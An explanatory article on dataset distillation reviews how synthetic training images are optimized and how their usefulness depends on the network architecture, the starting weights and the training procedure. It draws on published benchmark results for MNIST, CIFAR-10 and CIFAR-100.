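# How distilled datasets depend on the architecture and initialization used to create them

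## How a distilled dataset is made and tested

Dataset distillation, also known as dataset condensation, is a machine learning technique that replaces a large training set with a very small synthetic one. The synthetic examples are usually images. An optimizer adjusts their pixels until a neural network trained only on them does nearly as well on real test images as one trained on the full set. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the problem. In that paper, ten synthetic images, one per digit, replaced the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but only for a network that started from one particular set of weights.

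Researchers distill datasets partly to learn how compressible a training set is and partly for practical uses. For example, someone choosing between hundreds of network designs could first try each one on a tiny dataset. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, used a single network design to make 100 synthetic images, then trained 720 variants of that design on them. The search took 18.8 minutes, plus around 50 minutes to make the images, compared with 8,604 minutes on the full training set. For the ten designs that scored best on the small set, the ranking agreed fairly well with the one from full training (a correlation of 0.79). This use depends on the images working for networks that weren't used to make them.

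### Two nested loops

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. The architecture is the network's design, including the type, number and width of its layers and how they connect. The initialization is the weights' values before training, normally drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Training uses gradient descent to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Each step computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

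Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Dataset distillation wraps a second optimization around the first. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the real training set, $\mathcal{S}$ for the synthetic one, $\theta$ for the weights, and $\mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)$ and $\mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta)$ for the average loss on each set. The problem is then

$$\mathcal{S}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{T}}\big(\theta^{\mathcal{S}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\mathcal{S}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta).$$

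The inner loop, on the right-hand side, trains a network on the synthetic data. The outer loop, on the left-hand side, optimizes the synthetic data so that the trained network has a low loss on real data. Papers call this a bilevel problem because one optimization is nested inside another.

In their simplest version Wang and colleagues cut the inner loop down to a single step from starting weights $\theta_0$, with a learning rate $\tilde{\eta}$ that they optimize along with the images:

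$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde{\eta}\, \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_0), \qquad \text{then minimize } \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_1) \text{ over } \mathcal{S} \text{ and } \tilde{\eta}.$$

Each round of the algorithm draws a batch of real images and one or more sets of starting weights. From each set, it takes the gradient step on the synthetic images, then measures the updated network's loss on the real batch. The new weights $\theta_1$ are a differentiable function of the synthetic pixels, so the chain rule gives the effect of every pixel on that loss, and the algorithm nudges each pixel in the direction that lowers it. The labels stay fixed throughout, and the objective does not reward the image labeled "ship" for looking like a ship.

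The formulation is expensive. With more than one inner step, the derivative has to pass back through the whole sequence of updates, which costs a great deal of memory and computation. (Researchers call this unrolling.)

The loss that the algorithm minimizes depends on both the starting weights $\theta_0$ and the architecture, so the finished images are optimized for one kind of network, the distillation network. The network that somebody later trains on these images is the evaluation network. If its architecture differs, minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that the images will train it well. To reduce the dependence on starting weights, Wang and colleagues minimized the average loss over many random draws of $\theta_0$ instead of the loss from one.

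### Coresets and knowledge distillation

An older way to shrink a training set is to select a subset of the real examples, called a coreset. The examples can be chosen at random or by a heuristic such as herding, which adds images one at a time so that their average stays close to the average of the whole class. Unlike a coreset, a distilled dataset can contain synthetic images.

The gain from distilled images comes from optimizing them for training, not just from their being synthetic. Zhao and colleagues also trained a conditional GAN, an image generator meant to produce realistic pictures of a requested class, and used its output as training data. With ten images per class on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the GAN's images gave 27.9% accuracy, randomly chosen real ones 27.1%, and their optimized images 44.9%. Realism had no visible benefit in this comparison.

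Dataset distillation takes its name from knowledge distillation, which compresses a model by training a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher or several teachers. Dataset distillation in its original form shrinks the training data instead of the model, and the evaluation network trains without a teacher. Many recent methods use a teacher to supply labels, which complicates testing considerably.

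### Three matching objectives

To avoid unrolling, most later work replaced the outer loss with a matching objective. These methods optimize the synthetic data to have the same effect on the distillation network as the real data, but they differ in which effect they compare.

Gradient matching compares the direction in which each dataset pushes the weights. Zhao and colleagues started from the wish that a network training on $\mathcal{S}$ should follow the same path through weight space as one training on $\mathcal{T}$. If the two networks have nearly the same weights at step $t$, and the two datasets give nearly the same gradient there, they will have nearly the same weights at step $t+1$ as well. One network can then stand in for both, and the objective becomes

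$$\min_{\mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0 \sim P}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{S}}(\theta_t),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}^{\mathcal{T}}(\theta_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of random starting weights and $D$ is the distance between the two gradients. To compute $D$, the method takes one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients separately for each output node of each layer and adds up the results. A batch of synthetic ships should therefore change the network's weights in the same direction as a batch of real ships. The algorithm draws random weights, then adjusts the synthetic images class by class to bring the gradients together and trains the network briefly on the adjusted images. It repeats these last two steps for a set number of rounds before replacing the network with a newly initialized one, up to 1,000 times. With one image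 per class, it skips the brief training, so every gradient comes from an untrained network. The distillation network affects the result through $\nabla_\theta$, which has one entry for every weight. A different architecture has different weights, so two datasets may produce similar gradients on one network and different gradients on another.

The weak point of the argument is the word "nearly". Small mismatches at each step can add up over a long training run. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, found that they do: when they trained a network on images from a gradient-matching method, it got less and less close to where real data would have taken it as the number of real-data steps to be imitated grew. Their alternative, trajectory matching, compares weights after many steps. First they train a set of networks on the real data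 and save the weights after every epoch (one pass through the data). Each saved sequence $\theta^{*}_0, \theta^{*}_1, \dots$ is an expert trajectory. Distillation then picks a random point $\theta^{*}_t$ on a random trajectory, copies those weights into a student network, trains the student for $N$ steps on the synthetic images to reach $\hat{\theta}_{t+N}$, and computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat{\theta}_{t+N} - \theta^{*}_{t+M} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta^{*}_{t} - \theta^{*}_{t+M} \rVert^2}.$$

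The numerator is the distance between the student's parameters after $N$ updates on synthetic data and the expert's parameters after $M$ updates on real data, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. The denominator is the distance the expert's parameters moved during those $M$ updates. Dividing by it keeps the signal strong late in training, when the expert's parameters hardly change. The aim is for a few steps on synthetic data to reach the same parameters as many steps on real data.

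Trajectory matching still unrolls training, but only over $N$ steps. It also requires a stock of experts, which for CIFAR-10 is 200 networks that take about eight GPU-hours to train in total and about 60 megabytes each to store. The method depends on the distillation network more directly than gradient matching does, because its target is a list of weight values for one architecture, which can't be compared with another architecture's weights. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, a 2025 survey, covers several refinements that smooth the expert's path or vary its length, and all of them keep this dependence.

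Distribution matching gives up on training altogether and compares what the network computes from the images. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, treat a network as a feature extractor $\psi_\vartheta$, a function that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers, and minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\vartheta \sim P}\,\Big\lVert \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i} \psi_\vartheta(x_i) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{j} \psi_\vartheta(s_j) \Big\rVert^2$$

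for each class separately, where the $x_i$ are real images of the class and the $s_j$ synthetic ones. The average synthetic ship should have the same features as the average real ship. The weights $\vartheta$ are a fresh random draw in every iteration and the method never trains them, so there is no inner loop, and making 500 CIFAR-10 images was about 45 times faster than with the best gradient-matching method of the time.

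To explain why an untrained network yields useful features, Zhao and Bilen cite earlier findings that random networks roughly preserve distances, keeping images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They also show that distribution matching is closely related to gradient matching. For a batch from one class, the gradient at the last layer is a weighted average of features, with more weight on the images that the network gets most wrong, whereas distribution matching weights all images equally. The distillation network is $\psi$. Drawing its weights at random many times averages over initializations, but every draw has the same architecture. A later variant, *TGDD* (2025), uses expert trajectories, so its features come from networks that have trained on the real data.

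### The standard test

Most papers test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. They measure the size of a distilled dataset in images per class (IPC), usually 1, 10 or 50, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.02%, 0.2% or 1% of the training set.

Researchers usually use a small network called "the ConvNet" for both distillation and evaluation. It has three identical blocks. Each block slides 128 filters (3 by 3) across its input, rescales the results, sets negative values to zero, and halves the resolution by averaging neighbouring values. A linear layer then turns the output into a score for each class. Researchers add a fourth or fifth block for larger images.

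To test a method, researchers first use it to produce a synthetic dataset. They then train a new ConvNet with random initial weights on that dataset and measure its accuracy on the real test images. Zhao and colleagues make five synthetic sets, train 20 networks on each, and report the mean and standard deviation over all 100 networks. Cazenavette and colleagues train five networks. The accuracies below, in percent, come from these two papers.

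| Training data (CIFAR-10, ConvNet) | 1 IPC | 10 IPC | 50 IPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 14.4 | 26.0 | 43.4 |
| Herding | 21.5 | 31.6 | 40.4 |
| Gradient matching | 28.3 | 44.9 | 53.9 |
| Trajectory matching | 46.3 | 65.3 | 71.6 |

Training on the full dataset gives 84.8% accuracy. Distribution matching, on the figures that Cazenavette and colleagues quote, reaches 48.9% at 10 images per class and 63.0% at 50. The rows are not fully comparable, because the trajectory-matching runs used data augmentation (random crops, shifts and similar changes to the images during training) and the gradient-matching runs on CIFAR-10 did not. At 1 and 10 images per class, the trajectory-matching runs also used a preprocessing step that removes correlations between pixels. Still, distillation beats selection by a wide margin at every size. The gains shrink quickly as the dataset grows. For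 trajectory matching, going from 1 to 10 images per class adds 19 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds about six.

### Other networks, and two kinds of normalization

Tests on other architectures use a few well-known image classifiers. AlexNet, from 2012, is an early deep network with a few convolutional layers (layers of sliding filters, as in the ConvNet) followed by large fully connected ones. VGG stacks many layers of small filters, and the usual version, VGG11, has 11 layers with weights. ResNet has shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, which makes much deeper networks trainable; ResNet18 has 18 layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others, instead of stacking convolutions. *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses all four to test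 images distilled with a ConvNet.

More modern architectures are more accurate than the ConvNet when trained on real data. *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 93.7% accuracy for a ResNet18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 and 86.6% for the ConvNet. On data distilled with the ConvNet, the ConvNet is more accurate, by about 20 points for trajectory matching at 10 images per class. The accuracy lost in moving to a different architecture is called the cross-architecture gap.

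Names like "ResNet18" don't specify the normalization layer, which matters here. Normalization rescales a network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread to keep training stable. Instance normalization (IN) does this separately for each image. Batch normalization (BN) uses the mean and spread of a whole batch, then after training uses running averages collected during training. These statistics are unreliable when there are only a handful of synthetic images, so in their gradient-matching work Zhao and colleagues replaced BN with IN whenever they trained a VGG or ResNet on condensed images. Because two papers can both report a ResNet score but have trained different networks, careful comparisons use the names ResNet18-IN or ResNet18-BN.

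### Starting weights, architectures and training procedures

Whether distilled data "generalize" is really three questions, and the standard test bears on them very unevenly.

The standard score partly tests whether distilled data work from other starting weights, because every evaluation network begins from a new random draw. But those draws all come from the distribution used during distillation. Data optimized for one fixed start are a separate case, and so are networks that begin from pre-trained weights, which were learned on another task.

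The standard score does not measure whether a distilled dataset works on other architectures, because the dataset is both made and tested with a ConvNet. Testing on a new architecture always changes the kind of starting weights too, since a ResNet, for example, has no counterpart to the ConvNet's. It often changes the normalization layer as well.

Distilled images may not work under other training procedures. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the images come with a learned learning rate for each step, and the network trains on them in a set order. Zhao and colleagues compare that method with their own and argue that these learning rates help on the original architecture but hinder training on others. That is plausible, but the two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rates.

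Labels are now the larger complication. A hard label names one class. A soft label gives a probability for every class (mostly ship, a little truck) and now usually comes from a teacher network trained on the full real dataset. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) separates three protocols in use: hard labels, soft labels from one teacher, and a mixture of hard labels with soft labels from one or more teachers. The choice of protocol affects scores a great deal. In tests on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) found that stronger soft-label techniques at the evaluation stage consistently raised accuracy across distilled datasets from different methods, without any change to the images. *DD-Ranking* (2025) reports that papers also differ in how many soft labels they store per image, in the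 loss function, and in the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities.

A soft-label score therefore reflects both the images and the teacher, which has its own architecture. *DD-Ranking* proposes two checks. The first tests the images with hard labels. The second trains the same network under the same settings on randomly chosen real images, and credits the distilled set only with the difference in score.

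## Initialization: a lower bound and the first experiments

Random starting weights usually have little effect on the accuracy of a network trained on 60,000 real images, but they can matter a lot when the network takes only a few gradient steps on ten synthetic images. Wang and colleagues studied this in their 2018 paper, first with a proof for a very simple model and then with experiments on image classifiers.

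### One step from any starting point

The proof concerns linear regression. Each example has an input $x$, which is a list of $D$ numbers, and a target $y$. The model predicts $x \cdot \theta$, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Stack $M$ synthetic inputs as the rows of a matrix $\tilde{X}$ and put their targets in a vector $\tilde{y}$. One gradient step with learning rate $\tilde{\eta}$ gives

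$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^{\top}(\tilde{X}\theta_0 - \tilde{y}) = \Big(I - \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X}\Big)\theta_0 + \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{y}.$$

Assume that the real data have a single best solution $\theta^{*}$, which holds when no input feature is a linear combination of the others. For the step to land on $\theta^{*}$ from every start, $\theta_0$ must have no influence on the result. It appears only in the first term, so the matrix in front of it has to be zero:

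$$\tilde{X}^{\top}\tilde{X} = \frac{M}{\tilde{\eta}}\, I.$$

The identity matrix on the right has rank $D$, meaning it covers $D$ independent directions. The matrix on the left comes from only $M$ rows, so its rank is at most $M$. There must therefore be at least as many synthetic examples as input dimensions ($M \geq D$). $D$ examples are enough if one lies along each axis, with the matching coordinate of $\theta^{*}$ as its target, and $\tilde{\eta} = D$.

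The bound is large for images, since $D$ is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. It is slightly too high for MNIST, because some border pixels are black in every image and many solutions therefore fit the real data equally well. The same algebra then applies with $D$ replaced by the number of independent directions in the real inputs, which is still in the hundreds.

### An example in two dimensions

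Suppose the optimum is $\theta^{*} = (1,1)$, the only synthetic example is $x = (1,1)$ with $y = 1$, and the step size is 1. From $(0,0)$, the model predicts 0, which is too low by 1, so the step adds $(1,1)$ and reaches the optimum. From $(1,0)$, the model already predicts 1, so the loss is zero and the weights don't move, even though they are not optimal. From the optimum itself, the model predicts 2, so the step moves the weights away to $(0,0)$.

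With two examples, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each with target 1, the gradient of the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - (1,1))$, so one gradient step of size 2 reaches $(1,1)$ from any initialization.

The single example works from $(0,0)$ because its input equals $\theta^{*} - \theta_0$, the displacement from that start to the optimum. For any one known start, in any number of dimensions, an example with input $x = \theta^{*} - \theta_0$ and target $x \cdot \theta_0 + 1$ also works with step size 1. One example is therefore enough if the start is known, but the example then includes the starting weights, so it will look noisy if they are random noise.

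### Why further steps don't help the linear model

Wang and colleagues treat the bound as a limitation of using one step, and they introduce training with several steps partly to address it. Their update formula implies that extra steps don't remove the limitation in the linear model, though they don't draw this conclusion themselves. The gradient $\tilde{X}^{\top}(\tilde{X}\theta - \tilde{y})/M$ is a weighted sum of the synthetic inputs, so every step moves the weights along a combination of them. With fewer than $D$ inputs, at least one direction $v$ is perpendicular to them all, and $v \cdot \theta$ keeps its starting value throughout training. Using different examples at different steps doesn't help unless there are at least $D$ in total.

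The two-dimensional example shows this if we change the target to 2 and the step size to ½. The optimum is now a resting point, and $(0,0)$ still reaches it in one step. But $(1,0)$ moves only along $(1,1)$, to $(1.5, 0.5)$, where the prediction is exactly 2, so it stays there.

If each coordinate of the random initialization $\theta_0$ varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared distance to $\theta^{*}$ after training is at least $(D - M)\sigma^2$. For a linear model on MNIST with 100 synthetic images, that would be 87% of the total initial variance, $D\sigma^2$. With a single fixed initialization, $\sigma^2$ is zero and so is the bound. How much the remaining error hurts accuracy depends on how much real inputs vary in the directions that training did not correct.

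This argument applies only partly to neural networks. A convolutional layer takes small patches as input, and one image contains hundreds of them. In later layers, the features change as the network trains, so the same image can move the weights in new directions at later steps. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with random initializations, spreading a given number of images over several steps gave much better accuracy than using them all in one step.

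Later theory mostly studied a different problem. Kinoshita, Nishikawa and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks*, review results on ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. For the linear version, the first result called for as many synthetic examples as input dimensions, and a 2024 refinement reduced this to one per class. These results don't contradict the bound of Wang and colleagues, because ridge regression has the same solution whatever the starting weights. Kinoshita and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Luo and Xu, which bounds the error over a set of training algorithms and initializations.

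Kinoshita and colleagues prove that distilled data can train a two-layer network with $L$ hidden units well by gradient descent, on a task where only $r$ directions of a $d$-dimensional input affect the answer. The distilled data takes up about $r^2 d + L$ numbers of storage, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term is equivalent to storing $r^2$ inputs, which can be far fewer than $d$. They analyze a version of gradient matching that averages over several random starts. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a polynomial target and a special symmetric initialization, so it doesn't give a storage figure for real photographs. It does suggest that the complexity of the task may matter more than the pixel count. They cite estimates that MNIST has about 13 intrinsic dimensions and CIFAR-10 about 26. With 500 distilled images, gradient matching reaches roughly 98% accuracy on MNIST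 and 54% on CIFAR-10.

### One start or many

Wang and colleagues ran their MNIST experiments on LeNet, a small convolutional network. With full training, LeNet reaches about 99% accuracy on MNIST, and their CIFAR-10 network reaches about 80%. When distillation and evaluation started from the same fixed initial weights, training on 10 distilled images raised MNIST accuracy from 12.90% to 93.76%, and training on 100 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 8.82% to 54.03%.

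For random initializations, they optimized the images against 4 to 16 newly drawn sets of weights at each step, then tested the images on 200 networks with other random weights. With 100 images, accuracy averaged 79.50% on MNIST and 36.79% on CIFAR-10. The 93.76% MNIST result for a fixed initialization used only 10 images, so it isn't directly comparable with the 79.50%. With 100 images, a fixed initialization gives 96.6% on MNIST. Not knowing the initialization therefore lowers accuracy by about 17 points on each dataset.

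Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, repeated the comparison while optimizing the labels along with the images. They also distilled text by treating each sentence as a grid of numbers with one column per word. TREC50 in the table below is a set of questions that a model sorts into 50 types. The table gives accuracies in percent and, for random starts, standard deviations over 200 networks.

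| Task | Source | Synthetic examples | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 96.6 | 79.5 ± 8.1 |
| MNIST | Sucholutsky and Schonlau | 100 | 98.6 | 82.7 ± 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang and colleagues | 100 | 54.0 | 36.8 ± 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sucholutsky and Schonlau | 100 | 60.0 | 39.8 ± 0.8 |
| TREC50 | Sucholutsky and Schonlau | 500 | 57.6 | 11.0 ± 0.0 |
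| TREC50 | Sucholutsky and Schonlau | 1,000 | 67.4 | 42.1 ± 2.1 |

Optimized labels raise accuracy in both columns but leave most of the gap. On text, the size of the gap varies a lot. On film-review sentiment, 20 synthetic sentences gave a convolutional network 91.5% of its full-data accuracy from a fixed start and 85.2% from random ones. On a task that sorts questions into six types, 120 sentences gave a recurrent network (one that reads a sentence word by word) 98.2% from a fixed start and 78.9% from random ones.

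Random starts also remove much of distillation's advantage on MNIST, the easier dataset. Training on the average real image of each class reached 77.1% accuracy, about two points below the distilled images. On CIFAR-10, distillation kept a clear lead over the best set of real images, which reached 23.4%.

Images distilled for a fixed start often resemble random noise. Wang and colleagues say this is because they encode the particular starting weights as well as the training data. This happens in the linear example, where the input is the optimum minus the start. When the start varies, information about any one start is useless, and the images show recognizable features of their class, though those for the first few training steps still look noisier than the later ones.

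Both papers state that images made for one set of starting weights work poorly with another, but Wang and colleagues give no accuracy for that transfer. The table compares datasets that were each tested under the conditions they were made for, so it shows how much harder the random-start problem is. The drop in accuracy could be larger when fixed-start images are used on a network with different starting weights. The theorem on hidden trait transfer also assumes exactly shared starting weights, which is a demanding condition.

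### Starting from pre-trained weights

Wang and colleagues also distilled 100 images to adapt networks pre-trained on one set of digits to another. The sets included USPS, which has handwritten digits from US mail, and SVHN, which has photographed house numbers. In one version of the experiment, they knew the network's exact weights. In the other, they distilled against 2,000 networks pre-trained on the same data and tested the images on unseen networks.

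| Adaptation | No adaptation | Random real images | Distilled, known weights | Distilled, unknown weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 90.4 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 95.4 |
| USPS to MNIST | 67.5 | 87.1 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 51.6 | 84.6 | 96.2 | 85.2 |

When networks pre-trained on USPS are adapted to MNIST, not knowing their weights lowers accuracy by half a point. When they are pre-trained on SVHN, it lowers accuracy by 11 points, and the distilled images do barely better than randomly chosen real ones. Pre-training on the same data may make networks similar enough for one distilled set to suit them all, but evidently not always.

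They also adapted an AlexNet with known weights, pre-trained on ImageNet, to two other photograph collections. One distilled image per category gave 70.75% accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, compared with 75.57% for the full dataset, and 38.76% on the bird collection CUB-200, compared with 41.21%. Random real images gave 19.41% and 7.11%. These results are impressive for so few images, but because they involve only one set of weights, they don't show whether the images would work on an AlexNet with different weights.

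A data-poisoning experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a better idea of how much networks from the same family can differ. They optimized 100 images to make a trained digit classifier mistake zeros for ones after a single gradient step. On unseen classifiers, the attack succeeded on 71.4% of the zeros on average, with a standard deviation of 29.6 points. The classifiers were all about equally accurate before the attack.

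### Averaging over starts and stages of training

All three matching objectives average over initializations, either by redrawing the weights or by sampling from stored training runs. Methods based on infinitely wide networks can compute this average analytically with a kernel.

A weakness of gradient matching, which repeatedly restarts a single network, is that consecutive updates to the images come from similar weights. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (Zhou, Nezhadarya and Ba, 2022) replaces the single network with a pool of ten. Each iteration picks one network at random and uses it to turn real and synthetic images into features. It then solves for the best last layer on the synthetic features, measures that layer's error on the real features and adjusts the synthetic images to reduce that error. The chosen network then trains for one step on the updated synthetic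 images. After a network has trained for 100 such steps, a newly initialized one replaces it. The pool therefore contains networks from different initializations and at different stages of training.

The stage of training matters because an image that is useful to an untrained network may be of little use to one that already recognizes most of the classes. Zhou and colleagues list this as a separate kind of overfitting, alongside overfitting to a learning algorithm or an architecture. They tested the pool on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using one image per class. A pool of several networks did better than one network, and replacing networks too early or too late lowered accuracy. The differences were only around a point or two on an accuracy of about 27%, so neither choice is critical for this method.

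Another response is to accept the dependence, split training into phases, and distill a separate dataset for each. Kinoshita and colleagues analyze a procedure of this type, called progressive distillation, in which the network must train on the datasets in order.

### What dependence remains

With later methods, accuracy varies little between networks whose starting weights come from the same distribution. Zhou and colleagues compared five methods on MNIST with 100 images, and from random starts each averaged between 97.3% and 98.6%, with standard deviations of at most 0.1 points over five networks. With the same number of images, Wang and colleagues got 79.5 ± 8.1% from random starts and 96.6% from a fixed start. On CIFAR-10 the five methods ranged from 49.2% to 65.5%, with standard deviations below one point. The higher accuracy and smaller spread can't all be attributed to averaging over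 starts, because the later methods also use different networks, and their evaluation networks can train for much longer than the 30 updates that Wang and colleagues allowed.

Small deviations across seeds don't show how a distilled dataset performs with other initialization distributions. Software libraries differ in how they scale random weights to the size of a layer. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the gradient-, distribution- and trajectory-matching methods used one common scheme (Kaiming), while their own method used another (LeCun). Each method normally uses its own scheme for both distillation and evaluation. Wang and colleagues described their method as sensitive to the distribution of initializations. Sucholutsky and Schonlau noted in 2019 that all their initializations came from one distribution and that more varied ones needed testing. The choice may matter in practice. When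 Zhou and colleagues trained networks on images from a kernel-based method, they got much better results than Cazenavette and colleagues had reported for that method. Zhou and colleagues suggested that differences in initialization or in settings such as the learning rate might explain the gap, but didn't separate the two.

The evidence on training procedure is more direct. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with truncated unrolling, which optimizes the images through only the last 1, 2, 4 or 8 training steps. They evaluated both with the same network, optimizer and number of steps. Test accuracy with the images from truncated unrolling fell steadily as distillation went on. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the images had overfitted to training runs of that length. Unrolling more steps reduces the problem but takes more computation. They acknowledge that truncated unrolling needs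 careful tuning of the inner training, which they didn't attempt, so the comparison probably favors their method.

They also argue that their images should work with any optimizer, because the calculation that updates the images is separate from the one that trains the networks. This is reasonable, but the networks in the pool all train with Adam at a constant learning rate, and the comparison with unrolling doesn't vary the optimizer or the learning rate at evaluation.

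Papers also use "initialization" to mean the state of the synthetic images before optimization. This state can affect accuracy too, especially for very small sets. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026), three runs at one image per class differed by up to 2% in accuracy when only the random seed for the starting images changed. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* reports that two recent methods, DWA and EDC, lose considerable accuracy if the images begin as random noise. Zhou and colleagues' method is much less sensitive. Its final images look similar whether they begin as noise or photographs, and the best result, 27.8% compared with the default 27.2%, came from a mixture of the two.

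The starting images can also affect results on other architectures even when they make little difference on the distillation network. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (2024) examines an unrolling method whose developers had started from noise because the choice of starting images didn't affect their final accuracy. Starting from real photographs instead gave consistently better results on other architectures.

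## Accuracy on architectures not used in synthesis

To measure the cross-architecture gap, researchers usually distill a dataset with a ConvNet, train several other networks on it and compare their accuracies. Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 with 10 images per class. The table shows three of the methods they tested, including a version of gradient matching that augments real and synthetic images in the same way. Accuracies are in percent, and the brackets show each accuracy as a share of what the same network reaches when trained on the full dataset.

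| Distillation method | ConvNet-IN | VGG11-IN | ResNet18-IN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 49.5 (57%) | 41.1 (47%) | 37.4 (40%) |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 51.7 (60%) | 43.0 (49%) | 42.0 (45%) |
| Trajectory matching | 63.5 (73%) | 49.0 (56%) | 44.7 (48%) |
| All 50,000 real images | 86.6 | 88.1 | 92.6 |

The ResNet18 is six points more accurate than the ConvNet when trained on the full dataset, but 19 points less accurate when trained on the trajectory-matching images. On those images, the ResNet18 reaches about 48% of its full-data accuracy and the ConvNet reaches about 73%.

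Trajectory matching is the most accurate of the three methods on every network in the table, and it also has the largest gap. It beats augmented gradient matching by 12 points on the ConvNet but by less than 3 on the ResNet18. It is still the best choice of the three for training a ResNet18 on one of these datasets.

A method can reach high accuracy on the distillation network with a smaller gap than this. Zhou and colleagues' method, which regresses on features from a pool of networks, reached 65.6% on a ConvNet-BN and 53.0% on a ResNet18-BN, a drop of about 13 points. AlexNet can do worse than either ResNet. *Generative Dataset Distillation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on trajectory-matching images, 30 points below the ConvNet in the same row of its table.

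### Larger distilled datasets

The gap shrinks as the distilled dataset grows. The next table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for trajectory matching at two dataset sizes, again with ConvNet-IN as the distillation network. The other two networks use batch normalization, which works better for them when there are more images.

| Dataset | Images per class | ConvNet-IN | VGG11-BN | ResNet18-BN |
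|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 63.5 (73%) | 47.0 (52%) | 42.3 (45%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 71.6 (83%) | 63.3 (70%) | 58.5 (62%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 39.6 (69%) | 31.7 (47%) | 27.2 (36%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 47.0 (81%) | 49.0 (72%) | 46.4 (62%) |

In the last row the raw scores are almost equal, with VGG11-BN two points ahead of the ConvNet, but the shares are still far apart. When trained on all of CIFAR-100, a ResNet18-BN reaches 74.8% and the ConvNet only 57.8%, so at equal scores the ResNet has lost much more. The gap between their shares falls from 32 points to 19. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that the images still favor the ConvNet, but the stronger networks have enough data to partly offset this with their own advantages. The ResNet18-IN, which lacks the benefit of batch normalization, is still six points behind the ConvNet in raw accuracy.

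The gap is larger with very few images. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 with a wider ConvNet, the ConvNet reached 26.5% accuracy with one image per class and a ResNet18-IN reached 10.1%. With ten images per class, they reached 43.7% and 28.0%, so the ResNet's accuracy rose from 38% to 64% of the ConvNet's.

"Images per class" is a slightly misleading scale. Fifty per class is 500 images for CIFAR-10 but 5,000 for CIFAR-100, or a tenth of the original training set. A set that large is a less demanding test of distillation, because random subsets of real images also become useful. *Exploiting Inter-sample and Inter-feature Relations in Dataset Distillation* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on CIFAR-10 at sizes up to 1,000 images per class, using a ConvNet. At 10 per class, gradient matching beat random selection by 20 points. At 1,000 per class, random selection reached 78.4%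 and gradient matching 76.6%. Making the dataset larger therefore narrows the gap, but it also removes most of the reason for distilling.

### Later methods with small gaps

Deng and colleagues also developed a method whose accuracy hardly changes between networks. It adds two loss terms to IDM, an improved form of distribution matching. The first pulls the features of synthetic images from the same class closer together, so the classes are easier to tell apart. The second compares how features vary together in real and synthetic images, whereas ordinary distribution matching compares only average features. The table shows their CIFAR-10 comparison at 50 images per class.

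| Method | ConvNet | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 53.9 | 28.8 | 38.8 | 20.9 |
| Gradient matching with augmentation | 60.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 47.8 |
| Distribution matching | 63.0 | 60.1 | 57.4 | 52.9 |
| DataDAM | 67.0 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 60.2 |
| Deng and colleagues | 69.0 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

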